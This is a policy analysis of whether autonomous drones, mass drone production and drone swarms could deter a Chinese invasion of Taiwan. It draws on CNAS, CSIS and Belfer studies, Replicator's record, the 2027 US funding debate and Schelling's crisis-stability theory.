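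Timing therefore matters. If the same 200 drones arrive in two waves of 100 and the fleet recovers fully between them, it takes 40 hits instead of 120. Repeated waves can still work by using up the fleet's interceptors. A fleet with 160 interceptors that fires one at each drone could stop 80 drones in each of the first two waves but none in the third.

Decoys are a cheap way to overwhelm a fleet's defenses. Suppose a fleet can stop at most 80 drones. If 100 armed drones attack, 20 get through. If 100 unarmed decoys fly with them and the fleet cannot tell them apart, only about 40 of the 80 it stops are armed, so about 60 armed drones get through.

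### The Hellscape plan

Pettyjohn and Campbell, who work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American research group, turn Paparo's phrase into a plan that Taiwan could carry out by itself with tens of thousands of drones. They divide the approach to the island into four layers:

- **From 80 to 40 kilometres offshore**, long-range attack drones, explosive drone boats, underwater drones and a few cruise missiles attack any ship they find.
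- **From 40 to 5 kilometres**, drones lay sea mines that force landing craft to slow down and follow narrow lanes. Salvos of 15 to 20 attack drones then strike the craft from several directions. The craft carry only guns and shoulder-fired missiles, and have left the better-armed warships behind.
- **Over the last 5 kilometres**, which take about ten minutes to cross, soldiers on shore can see the landing craft and aim small drones, rockets and short-range missiles at them.
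- **On the beach**, mines block the few exits while small drones attack the troops and unloading ships.

The attacks become denser towards the shore, partly because shorter-range weapons are cheaper and partly because jamming matters less when the defenders can see their targets.

In the plan's outer layer, each drone searches a set area with its own sensors and strikes any ship it encounters, without contact with the others. These drones are autonomous weapons because no person chooses which ship to strike, but they operate separately rather than as a swarm. Taiwan could therefore do without coordination between drones, the least proven part of the technology. The drawback is that several drones may attack the same ship, wasting some of them.

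Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate the effect of a raid by multiplying four probabilities: that the weapon works, that it gets through and hits, that it hits a ship no other weapon has hit, and that the hit disables or sinks the ship. For a drone like the Iranian Shahed, they assume 50%, 50%, 50% and 20%, which gives 2.5%, so 100 drones would disable two or three ships. For a Harpoon cruise missile, they assume 90%, 50%, 50% and 70%, which gives about 16%, so 50 missiles would disable seven or eight. With these figures, drones disable ships more cheaply than Harpoons only if a drone costs less than about a sixth as much as a Harpoon.

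These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and halving any one of them halves the result. The formula also leaves out saturation, since it gives each weapon the same 50% chance of getting through however many others fly with it, as in the right-hand column of the table. If a mixed raid overwhelmed the defences, the estimate of about ten ships would be too low. Even so, ten ships would be a small part of an invasion fleet backed by a navy with more than 140 major surface warships, and Taiwan would need many such raids.

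### What each side pays

Strategists use the cost exchange to compare what the attacker spends with what the defender spends to stop the attack. The attacker here is whoever launches the drones, even if the drones are protecting Taiwan from invasion.

Benjamin Jensen, a wargaming expert at CSIS, told Task & Purpose that $100,000 drones were destroying "multi-million dollar radars" in the 2026 Iran war. If a radar costs $2 million, about the least that phrase could mean, Iran would destroy more value than it spent as long as more than one drone in 20 destroyed a radar.

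That calculation compares the drone with its target, but stopping the drone can cost much more or much less than the drone itself. A navy that fires a $2 million missile at each $100,000 drone spends 20 times as much as the drone's owner. But Pettyjohn and Campbell credit the Surveyor, a $15,000 interceptor drone, with bringing down thousands of Russian attack drones in Ukraine. A defender who needs two Surveyors for each $100,000 drone spends $30,000, less than a third of what the attacker spends. If the attacking drone cost $30,000, both sides would spend the same amount.

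Cheap drones therefore have a cost advantage over defenders who rely on expensive missiles, as most navies still do, but could lose it to defenders who buy cheap interceptors in the same numbers. In the saturation model, once a salvo contains more drones than the defender can intercept, each extra drone scores one more hit, and each extra interception the defender can make per salvo prevents one. Over time, the side whose extra weapons cost less gains an advantage.

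A poor cost exchange also matters less when the target is valuable. A captain will sensibly fire a $2 million missile at a much cheaper drone to save a ship worth hundreds of millions. The fleet is in danger when it uses up its missiles faster than it can replace them, because a ship with empty launchers has to withdraw or take the hits.

### What wargames and studies have found

The most favourable results come from US Air Force wargames. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that swarms of fairly cheap, highly autonomous drones proved decisive in games that the service ran alone and with independent organisations. The drones in those games were networked, so the results may not hold if Chinese jammers break the links. Wargame designers also decide beforehand how well each weapon performs, so a game can explore what a working swarm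 would change but is poor evidence that the swarm would work.

Other war games ended in Chinese defeat but did not specifically examine autonomous weapons, as Klare (2023), a critic of Replicator, points out in *The Race to Amass the Most Drones Will Only Bring Us Closer*. In 2022, CSIS repeatedly simulated an invasion in which the United States and Japan came to Taiwan's aid. By Klare's account, China failed to take the island each time but devastated it, and the United States and Japan suffered their worst losses since the Second World War. China also lost a CNAS game that year.

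If China already loses such games, drones might add less to deterrence than their supporters claim. They could still reduce the defenders' losses, or let Taiwan hold out if its allies stayed away, which is the case Pettyjohn and Campbell have in mind. To measure this, game designers would have to play the same invasion with and without the drones, and with and without American help.

CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) describes how the United States, Taiwan and China might use different types of drone. It illustrates these uses with kill chains, the steps from finding a target to hitting it, rather than a full wargame. A kill chain can help identify the step at which a mission would fail, but it does not measure the probability of success against a whole fleet. The study also includes a dataset of international drone transfers and builds on earlier CNAS work on Ukraine, which found that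 drones were an evolution in existing ways of fighting and had not revolutionised war.

*Hellscape for Taiwan* is more ambitious, but it is a concept supported by some arithmetic, and Pettyjohn and Campbell say that Taiwan should test and refine it. The studies make it plausible that drones would considerably increase an invader's losses, but do not establish that they would defeat an invasion.

### Range and payload

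Small drones are cheap partly because they don't fly far or carry much. Unless the United States stationed troops on Taiwan, its forces would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so there would be fewer of them. For example, if Replicator's budget of roughly $1 billion bought 4,000 systems, each would cost $250,000 on average, including software and testing. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that the plan suits Taiwan better than the United States.

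Taiwan faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. First-person-view drones reach about 5 kilometres, but the large amphibious ships would stop farther out and send landing craft ahead. To attack those ships from dispersed sites, Taiwan would need drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres and a warhead of 50 to 100 kilograms, and even these would probably not sink a ship. Drone boats carrying at least 180 kilograms of explosive might sink one because they strike at the waterline, and Ukraine has sunk large Russian warships with such boats. But most of the boats Taiwan is developing have less than the 750-kilometre range that Pettyjohn and Campbell want.

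Advocates argue that drones could disrupt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan without sinking the ships. A drone that wrecks a ship's radar or communications can force the ship out of the operation for days. By one estimate, the Chinese navy's amphibious ships can land only 19,000 troops in one trip, while the Allies landed about 156,000 on the first day in Normandy. The ships would have to make repeated crossings, so disabling one in the first wave would also reduce the number of troops China could land in later waves. China plans to add civilian vessels, but these would be easy targets until its troops controlled a landing area. The argument is strong if the invasion must succeed quickly, but weaker if China can wait for repairs and try again.

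### Countermeasures

The Belfer Center reports that autonomous platforms had become less effective in Ukraine since late summer 2024 as jamming, false satellite signals and other defences improved. It expects Chinese guns, jammers and directed-energy weapons to have a similar effect. It concludes that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons more urgently, but that the ones it would want for Taiwan were at least five years from ready.

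The Hellscape plan partly avoids this delay by using simpler machines. For example, an underwater drone could let a set number of ships pass before exploding, as some mines do, to improve its chance of hitting a valuable target. Attack drones could carry a small radar that locks onto any ship. Pettyjohn and Campbell prefer radar because they doubt the camera-based recognition common in Ukraine would work at sea.

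A drone that attacks any ship is hard to jam but easy to fool with decoys. China would probably saturate the drones with targets of little value by surrounding its transports with militia boats carrying radar reflectors and false heat sources. If half the objects that attract the drones are decoys or boats of little value, about half the hits are wasted, and Taiwan needs twice as many drones for the same effect. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept this waste in exchange for a force that works without communications, which is reasonable only if the drones remain cheap and plentiful.

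### Chinese manufacturing strength

China is well placed to outproduce Taiwan in drones. Robertson reports that the Chinese company DJI controls 90% of the consumer drone market. Taiwan makes an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year and hopes to make 180,000 a year by 2028, while Ukraine makes about 200,000 a month. Taiwan's manufacturers also have higher costs because they have to avoid Chinese parts. Based on Pettyjohn and Campbell's probabilities, disabling 100 ships with drones alone would take 4,000 long-range drones, but the drones Taiwan makes now are small models.

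Klare argues that an American build-up would start an arms race and leave both sides with large drone forces of roughly equal strength. He expects these to inflict enormous losses without giving either side a quick victory, and fears that the losing side would be tempted to use nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center supports Replicator but warns that a race in autonomous weapons could favour Beijing, which has more industrial capacity and lower production costs.

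Supporters can reply that China has to carry an army across the strait and keep it supplied, which its drones cannot do. Taiwan could therefore stop the invasion by disabling enough transports, even if it lost the contest between drones. But Chinese drones and aircraft would be hunting Taiwan's launch crews, with at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours by Pettyjohn and Campbell's estimate. Whether the reply holds depends on how many crews survive the opening bombardment. Mobile launchers, decoys and air defences may matter as much to their survival as the number of drones.

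### Attacks that drones do not stop

China could also put pressure on Taiwan without landing troops. The Belfer Center considers a blockade China's most likely strategy, and expects US leaders to respond to one by limiting autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying advanced mines, because of the risk of escalation. The scenario of *Lights Out?*, a wargame that CSIS ran 26 times, begins with Chinese coastguard and militia vessels boarding and seizing merchant ships bound for Taiwan. Drones that attack every ship in an area would be counterproductive there, because they could sink the merchant ships that Taiwan was trying to protect.

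Pettyjohn and Campbell's best answer is that only a full invasion would assure China control of Taiwan, so deterring one would be valuable even if China turned to a blockade instead. But a government that spent most of its defence budget on drones to defend its beaches would have less left for escorts, fuel reserves and other defences against a blockade.

### What Replicator delivered

Hicks promised "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and the U.S. Department of Defense gave August 2025 as the deadline. Hicks and Sherman write in *Move Fast and Scale* (June 2026) that Replicator was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025. They rely on public statements for the months after that. A former officer at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that coordinated the programme, said that troops had received "hundreds" of systems by the time he left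 in June 2025, and that thousands more were on contract.

Hicks and Sherman say they cannot tell whether manufacturers delivered the rest in time, but the public evidence suggests that the manufacturers probably did not. To reach even 2,000 by the end of August, manufacturers would have had to deliver more in about two months than in the whole year before. The Wall Street Journal reported delays, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in 2025 only that the programme had made "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands.

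Replicator sped up buying. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the launch, while the Pentagon normally takes one to two years to match a military need to a weapon. Most of the contracts went to companies outside the traditional defence industry. Hicks's account of these decisions is first-hand but not neutral, since she had called the programme a referendum on her leadership. The Pentagon has since moved Replicator into a new group with a far larger budget request. But Replicator's value as a deterrent depends on the force that existed by the deadline, and hundreds of systems are a small fraction of the tens of thousands in the Hellscape plan.

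### Deterring with software a rival cannot see

China can count warships in satellite photographs, but it cannot see whether the software in a crate of drones will recognise a landing ship in heavy rain. A state has as much reason to boast about software that fails as about software that works, so a rival should give the boast little weight. A realistic public test would be more convincing, but it would also help the rival design decoys and jammers.

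Hicks's team tried to solve this by publicising Replicator's purpose, scale and deadline while keeping most of the systems and all the operational plans secret. Within days of the launch, Chinese state television broadcast a segment on the plan that included a hologram of Hicks, and a year later it ran a half-hour programme. Chinese commentators called the plan "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy", according to Hicks and Sherman. This shows that China noticed the plan, but not that the plan deterred anyone, because Chinese media would probably have mocked it whether or not military planners were worried.

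A state can make a hidden capability more believable by displaying its drones and factories while concealing the software, or by pointing to similar weapons that have worked in combat. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend that Taiwan publish an unclassified version of a review of its drone doctrine, partly to show China that Taiwan is prepared. Exercises help only if the rival can observe some part of them. Paparo said in December 2025 that his forces were practising with Replicator systems live, but "in secure spaces", which trains the crews without showing Beijing much.

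Supporters also argue that secrecy can deter by itself, because a cautious planner who cannot measure the danger has to allow for the worst. Secrecy is less likely to deter a leader who already believes that American technology is overrated, because that leader can take the lack of evidence as confirmation.

Even a rival who expects the drones to work may attack if holding back looks worse. Suppose a government values taking Taiwan at 100 and expects fighting and retaliation to bring a loss of 30. If it values continued peace at 0, it will attack only if it thinks it has more than a 30% chance of success. If it expects peace to bring a loss of 20, for example because Taiwan seems to be separating permanently, it will attack at any chance above 10%. In 1941 Japan's leaders attacked the United States, although many of them doubted that they could win a long war, because an oil embargo had made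 waiting seem worse. Drones might push China's estimate of its chances below 30%, but getting it below 10% would take a much stronger force, or a political understanding that made waiting more acceptable to Beijing.

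## What does automated weapons production add to deterrence?

A government that expects heavy losses from a drone force may still attack if it thinks the drones will run out. Supporters of automated production want to remove that hope. If a state can replace drones nearly as fast as it loses them, an enemy gains little by trying to outlast its supply, so both the stockpile and the replacement rate should deter an attack.

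The American war with Iran made this argument more urgent in 2026. A Congressional Research Service report found that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls" in US munitions (cited in Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). In an opinion essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) lists drone-manufacturing capacity first among four things that will determine military power, and thinks the United States should have built the capacity for a surge in drone production before the war.

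### How long a stockpile lasts

Suppose a state starts a war with *D* drones, loses *L* a day and makes *M* a day. If losses exceed output, the stock lasts

*D* / (*L* − *M*) days.

The table shows the result for 50,000 drones and losses of 5,000 a day.

| Drones made per day | Days until the stock runs out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 |
| 4,000 | 50 |
| 4,500 | 100 |
| 5,000 | never |

Extra output matters most when production is already close to the rate of loss. Making the first 1,000 drones a day makes the supply last only two and a half days longer, while going from 4,000 to 4,500 a day adds fifty days.

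Factories make little difference to a short war. Over three days, output of 4,000 a day adds 12,000 drones to an initial stockpile of 50,000. An attacker that expects the beach landings to decide the war within a week will worry mainly about the stockpile. If it plans to wear the defender down over months, the factories lower its chance of success and raise its likely losses.

Few arms factories run at full speed in peacetime, so the stock also has to last until they reach it. If output starts at 1,000 a day and climbs steadily to 4,000 over a month, the 50,000 drones run out on about the sixteenth day. The state would need a stock of 75,000 just to last the month.

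In a long war, a side can use only about as many drones a day as it makes, so commanders would ration them before they ran out. If daily production is too small to overwhelm the enemy's defences, commanders would have to save up drones for several days between attacks, and the enemy could use the pauses to reload.

### What machines and people do in the factories

Machines already make most of the parts of a small drone. They place chips on circuit boards, wind copper wire onto motors and cut frames from carbon fibre. People still do much of the final assembly, such as soldering wires, fitting cables and testing the finished drone. Robots can do some of this work, but they handle loose cables badly, and engineers have to reprogram them when the design changes. Ferguson reports that product cycles in Ukraine now last only weeks, which makes a flexible workforce more useful than it would be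 in a car plant.

The best-known American attempt at mass production is Arsenal-1, the factory Anduril is building near Columbus, Ohio. Its first product is the Fury, a jet-powered drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first one left the line on 27 July 2026, and the line can make up to 150 a year, according to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury autonomous aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*. Anduril says the finished site will make tens of thousands of weapons a year, but Dayton Daily News' *Anduril, one year later* reports that the company will add buildings one at a time until 2035.

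Arsenal-1 depends more on simple design than on robots. Stone (2026) reports in *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* that Anduril chose aluminium over titanium, borrowed composite techniques from recreational boat makers, and picked a commercial business-jet engine because suppliers already made it in quantity. The plant also needs many workers. It had about 50 in early 2026 and more than 300 by October, according to company figures in J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026), and Anduril has promised about 4,000 jobs by 2035. With 4,000 workers, even 40,000 weapons a year would be only ten per worker. Anduril also plans a "highly automated" plant, described in American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026), but it would make parts for submarines.

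Ukraine and China make far more drones, most of them much smaller and simpler than the Fury. Ferguson says Ukraine produces and uses 10,000 to 20,000 a day, and President Volodymyr Zelensky expects ten million in 2026. An older estimate of 200,000 a month comes to fewer than 7,000 a day. Ferguson also expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, but he doesn't separate weapons from camera drones, which probably make up most of the total. The Chinese figure therefore indicates how much production China could convert to military use, which would take some time.

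The US Army's plan is much smaller. Its Drone Dominance programme would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). At losses of 5,000 a day, the drones would last 68 days.

| Producer | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenal-1, Fury aircraft, capacity in 2026 | up to 150 a year | 0.4 |
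| Drone Dominance, planned purchases | 340,000 over two years | about 470 |
| Ukraine, estimate from June 2026 | 3.7–7.3 million a year | 10,000–20,000 |
| Ukraine, Zelensky's forecast for 2026 | 10 million | about 27,000 |
| China, civilian drones included, forecast for 2026 | 8–15 million | 22,000–41,000 |

Ukraine is the best evidence that production can sustain a defence. It uses drones about as fast as it makes them, so its front line depends far more on daily production than on stockpiles. But Ukraine is poor evidence that production deters, because it built most of this capacity after the 2022 invasion and Russia has kept fighting despite it. Taiwan would also have neither the years Ukraine had to build up production nor a land border with friendly countries.

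### Parts and explosives

A factory can assemble only as many drones as its scarcest part allows, however many robots it has on the assembly line. A quadcopter has four motors, so a plant making 4,000 a day needs 16,000 motors a day. If suppliers deliver only 10,000, the plant makes 2,500 drones, and the stock in the example lasts 20 days instead of 50.

The motors need strong magnets containing neodymium, a rare-earth metal. A typical small motor has 14 of them, so the same plant would use more than 200,000 magnets a day. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets containing them. Within two months, shortages had stopped some car production lines in other countries.

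China also dominates the supply of lithium battery cells. When it sanctioned Skydio in October 2024, the American drone maker had to limit customers to one battery per drone while it looked for other suppliers, even though it assembled its drones in the United States. Domestic assembly does little to protect supply if an essential part still comes from the country the drones are meant to deter.

Chips are less of a problem for the simplest drones, which use cheap, older types of processor that several countries make. Drones that recognise targets need more powerful processors. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so an invasion of the island could cut the supply of some of these processors just as demand rose.

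Every attack drone also needs a warhead. If each warhead holds 1.5 kilograms of explosive, producing 4,000 drones a day would take six tonnes of explosive daily. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986, and the Army did not order a new plant, in Kentucky, until 2024. Explosives factories are hard to expand quickly because they need large safety distances and specialised staff. Anduril has ruled out using explosives at its Ohio site, so workers elsewhere would have to fit the warheads to any armed weapons built there.

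A state can reduce these risks by storing parts. Magnets and motors keep for years and take up little space, so a state may do better to buy a year's supply than another assembly line. Batteries lose capacity in storage and some explosives degrade, so factories need a steady supply of both. The Trump administration has asked for more than $48 billion for critical minerals, according to Mesa, but the money is part of the same stalled package as its drone programme.

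### The American request for $54 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon office that absorbed Replicator, received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Less than a third, $16.9 billion, would buy unmanned systems. Oliverio lists $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, with the rest going to staff, institutional systems and software that lets machines work together.

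A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the DAWG could take up to five years to spend the money. It would focus mainly on buying and operating drones in the first years, then cut back to a level that kept production lines active without overproducing. In the model, the early purchases would build up *D* and the later ones would preserve the ability to raise *M*.

By early December 2026, Congress had approved almost none of this. The administration had put the $53.6 billion in a $350 billion package separate from the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It wanted to pass the package through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve some kinds of spending by a simple majority. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky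 and uncoordinated" and included $1 billion for the DAWG in its own bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion. The committees therefore offered about 2% and 6% of the request, and neither bill had become law.

On 14 October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money to scale up production, and spoke of moving from hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones to millions. This is probably largely the same money as the $53.6 billion, which MeriTalk places inside the reconciliation request, although Oliverio treats the two figures as separate.

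The chances of getting the money fell in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats* reports that they intended to block the full defence request once they took over in January. The Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, said it was an "open question" whether his party had the votes to pass the package before then, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Without the money, the Pentagon may favour cheap autonomous weapons over expensive ones. Even so, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, expected it to buy less and move more slowly, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*.

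The disagreement also concerns how to pay for production. Hegseth described the $50 billion as a one-time investment. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones and munitions needs steady funding and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". The committee's argument is stronger if the aim is to deter with production. Manufacturers are unlikely to keep machines and trained workers idle for years after a single large order, and a rival who expects the orders to stop can wait until that capacity is gone.

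### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as an attempt to bring buying and fighting together, so that operators, engineers and companies can adapt drones quickly. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command, which has a target date of 1 October 2027.

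A memo issued on 30 November and obtained by Vincent sets out Project Agincourt's timetable (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon must send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the Autonomous Warfare Command must have an initial operating capability by October. Production is part of the command's mission, which includes working with industry to build and sustain unmanned forces "while winning the cost exchange".

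Vincent writes that the command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the National Law Review, the president can create it alone, as Donald Trump did when he re-established Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm a four-star commander, and Congress might have to pass a law to give the command its own budget and buying powers. A Senate committee's defence policy bill would authorise a similar command, but the House version would not, and support for it looked weak in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

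Money is another problem, because the start-up funds were to come from the reconciliation bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). If Congress does not act, the memo allows the defence secretary to delegate the powers he already has. The Pentagon could therefore meet the October 2027 deadline with a commander and a headquarters but few additional drones.

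### Factories as targets

An enemy can stop replacement by destroying the factories. Suppose one plant makes all 4,000 drones a day in the example, and the enemy destroys it on the fifth day. The remaining 45,000 drones last nine more days, so the stock runs out after 14 days instead of 50. If ten plants make 400 a day each and the enemy destroys two of them on the fifth day, the stock lasts 30 days.

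In the Second World War, spreading production over many smaller sites helped Germany make about 40,000 aircraft in 1944, up from about 25,000 in 1943, despite heavy Allied bombing. The Allies then bombed the synthetic fuel plants, which were much harder to disperse, and many of the new aircraft could not fly for lack of fuel. An enemy facing dozens of drone workshops might likewise look for the one magnet plant or explosives works that supplies them all.

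Small drones suit dispersed production because workers can assemble them at benches in ordinary buildings. Highly automated lines are harder to disperse because their expensive machines pay for themselves only at high volume. A country may have to choose between the cheapest production and the production most likely to survive an attack. Anduril is putting much of its future capacity on one 500-acre campus, although it also has plants in several other U.S. states and in Australia.

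A drone factory in Ohio is far harder for China to attack than one in Taiwan, but its drones have to cross the Pacific. Ferguson suggests drone factories in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea as a hedge against a Chinese attack. All three are within range of Chinese missiles, and during a blockade only the factories in Taiwan could supply the island without sending ships or aircraft past Chinese forces. But those factories would run short of imported parts, so drones and parts already on the island are worth more to Taiwan than a larger factory abroad.

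### Stockpiles that go out of date

A large stockpile of small drones would be quite cheap. To make the stock in the example last 50 days without any factory, a state would need another 200,000 drones. At the price Drone Dominance would pay, about $2,900 each, these would cost roughly $590 million. That is about 1% of the DAWG request, so a sceptic could ask why the state needs surge capacity at all.

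The best argument for automated production is that drones quickly become obsolete. If half of a stockpile of 50,000 drones became useless every six months as the enemy improved its jammers and decoys, only 12,500 would still be effective after a year. To keep 50,000 effective drones, the state would have to make about 190 a day, at a cost of some $200 million a year. The six-month figure is only an illustration, and drones may become obsolete more slowly in peacetime, when an enemy has fewer chances to study them.

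Hegseth drew a similar lesson from Ukraine when he announced the new command. He said no single type of drone wins wars, and called for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". On this view, a factory is valuable mainly because it can switch to a new design within weeks. A plant that makes a million identical drones a year but needs six months to retool would be less useful than its output suggests.

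Software updates can keep some stored drones useful, and technicians can update thousands of drones without rebuilding any. But an update cannot replace a worn battery or make a radio work on frequencies its hardware doesn't cover. Designers can make radios and cameras easy to swap, which extends a drone's life at some extra cost. Someone still has to make the new radios, so updates reduce the need for production but don't remove it.

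### What a rival can see

Factories have an advantage over secret software as a deterrent because a rival can check that they exist. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and local news and job advertisements reveal much more. For example, WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026), about the company's Fury, reported how many aircraft three shifts could build each month, how many people worked at the factory and how many jobs were open.

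This openness hurts a state that plans to build more weapons than its factories can make. China can read about the unfunded request in Washington, and it can compare a target of millions of drones with a production line that makes 150 aircraft a year. Its planners are more likely to base their decisions on what the United States could make in the next year than on what Arsenal-1 might make in 2035.

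A surge during a crisis is also visible. If factories add night shifts and buy up magnets and explosives, a rival may think the state is preparing to attack. In the earlier example, output took a month to reach its peak, so a rival that had decided to fight would do better to attack at the start of that month, before the stock grew. Steady production in peacetime avoids this problem, but the state has to pay for drones it will probably never use.

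## Do drone swarms make it more tempting to strike first?

A drone force built to prevent an attack can provoke one if a rival fears losing its aircraft and missiles in a single night and decides to use them first. Crisis stability is high when neither side would gain by striking first. Drones can raise or lower it, depending mainly on which targets they can reach and how well they would survive an attack.

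### How fear can start a war

The American economist Thomas Schelling illustrates the danger with a burglary in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A householder goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may suspect the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other has the same suspicion, so one of them may fire in self-defence although neither wanted a fight. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He was mainly concerned with American and Soviet nuclear forces.

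A government in this position has to compare the expected losses from striking first and from waiting. Suppose it would lose 20 by striking first, including the retaliation it expects, 100 by being struck, and nothing if peace holds. If it sees a 10% chance that its rival will attack, waiting has an expected loss of 10, so it waits. At 30%, waiting has an expected loss of 30, and striking first has the smaller loss. The threshold is 20%, the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck. If the government then disperses its forces so that it would lose only 30 by being struck, the threshold rises to 20/30, or 67%, and it can wait even when an attack looks much more likely.

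Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the critical risk. His formula also varies the loss from striking first depending on whether the rival was about to attack, but the simple version is enough to compare different kinds of force. The table's other cases, like the 20% and 67% ones, use made-up losses.

| Situation | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck | Strikes if it thinks an attack is more likely than |
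|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' forces are exposed | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| The state gets drones that can destroy more of its rival's forces | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| The rival gets such drones | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| The state disperses its own forces | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| The rival disperses its forces | 60 | 100 | 60% |

Drones that are good at destroying the other side's forces lower both governments' threshold for striking first, whichever one owns the drones. Dispersing forces raises that threshold for both, because more of the rival's weapons would survive a first strike and could retaliate. Schelling drew the odd conclusion that a state may benefit from paying to make its enemy's forces safer.

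Schelling found that calm calculation does not make each side's fear feed the other's without limit. If both governments know what each side stands to lose and neither thinks an unprovoked attack likely enough to justify striking, each can see that the other has no reason to strike either. But fear does build up if frightened people become more likely to shoot, or if warning systems make mistakes. A radar crew that demands less evidence will miss fewer attacks, but it will also mistake more seagulls for bombers. The rival, now in more danger from a false alarm, has reason to make its own system more sensitive.

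Suppose a warning system detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of nights without one. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 1,000, an alarm is real about 8% of the time. In a crisis, when the chance is one in 100, that rises to about 48%. A government that strikes first when it thinks an attack is at least 20% likely would ignore the alarm in calm times and strike in the crisis. If its threshold were 67%, it would wait in both cases.

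### What swarms do to the threshold

Launching many drones at once most clearly makes striking first more tempting. If a hundred drones reach an airfield together, most of the aircraft will still be on the ground, whereas crews may have time to fly the remaining aircraft away if the drones arrive one at a time. Autonomy makes a simultaneous launch easier because the attacker does not need a pilot and a radio link for each drone.

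The low cost of drones also makes a first strike more tempting. A state can assign several drones to every parked aircraft and leave them in position for months without running short elsewhere. Attacking with drones also puts few of its own people at risk. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* argues that this could lower the losses a state expects from starting a war.

Hiding drones can reduce or increase the temptation to strike first, depending on where they are hidden. Drones in a state's own warehouses are hard to destroy, so their owner can wait. Drones hidden beside a rival's runways give the rival almost no warning, so it needs less certainty of an attack before striking first. They also make the rival more suspicious in general and raise its estimate of the chance of attack, because finding nothing at the border does little to reassure a government that knows an ordinary lorry can carry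 such weapons.

The argument for large numbers depends on dispersal. Schelling supposed that a state needed about 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and that each attacking missile had a 50% chance of destroying one on the ground. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire about 200 to leave 100. The attacker needs 800 against a force of 400, and 2,400 against a force of 800. Larger forces on both sides can therefore be more stable than smaller ones.

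The same reasoning favours large drone forces only if their owners spread them out, because the number of storage sites matters more than the number of drones. If a state keeps 10,000 drones in 100 containers, its enemy has 100 targets, and each missile that hits one could destroy 100 drones.

Quick replacement also makes a first strike less rewarding. A state that lost 20,000 drones on the first night and made 4,000 a day could replace them in five days. The attacker would have to exploit its advantage within that time or destroy the factories as well.

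Ellsberg's example shows how a state can get the worst of these effects. In the late 1950s the United States planned to put nuclear missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles could do great damage if the Americans fired first, but a Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them. They therefore gave the Soviet Union more reason to fear an American attack and more to gain by striking first, while adding little to American retaliation.

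Long-range drones stored in a few places near China could have the same fault. The Belfer Center notes that autonomous weapons take up less space and need fewer people, so American commanders can more easily use them close to the Chinese mainland. It also warns that Beijing could see the build-up as provocative, and that the resulting tension could cause the war the United States wants to prevent.

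### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, after about 18 months of preparation, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones it had smuggled into the country. According to Breaking Defense, agents hid the drones under the roofs of prefabricated wooden cabins, which trucks carried close to the bases. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine had used 117 drones. They struck four bases, including Olenya in the Arctic and Belaya in Siberia. Janes reported in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that the munitions in a fifth load exploded on the way to Ukrainka, a base near the Chinese border.

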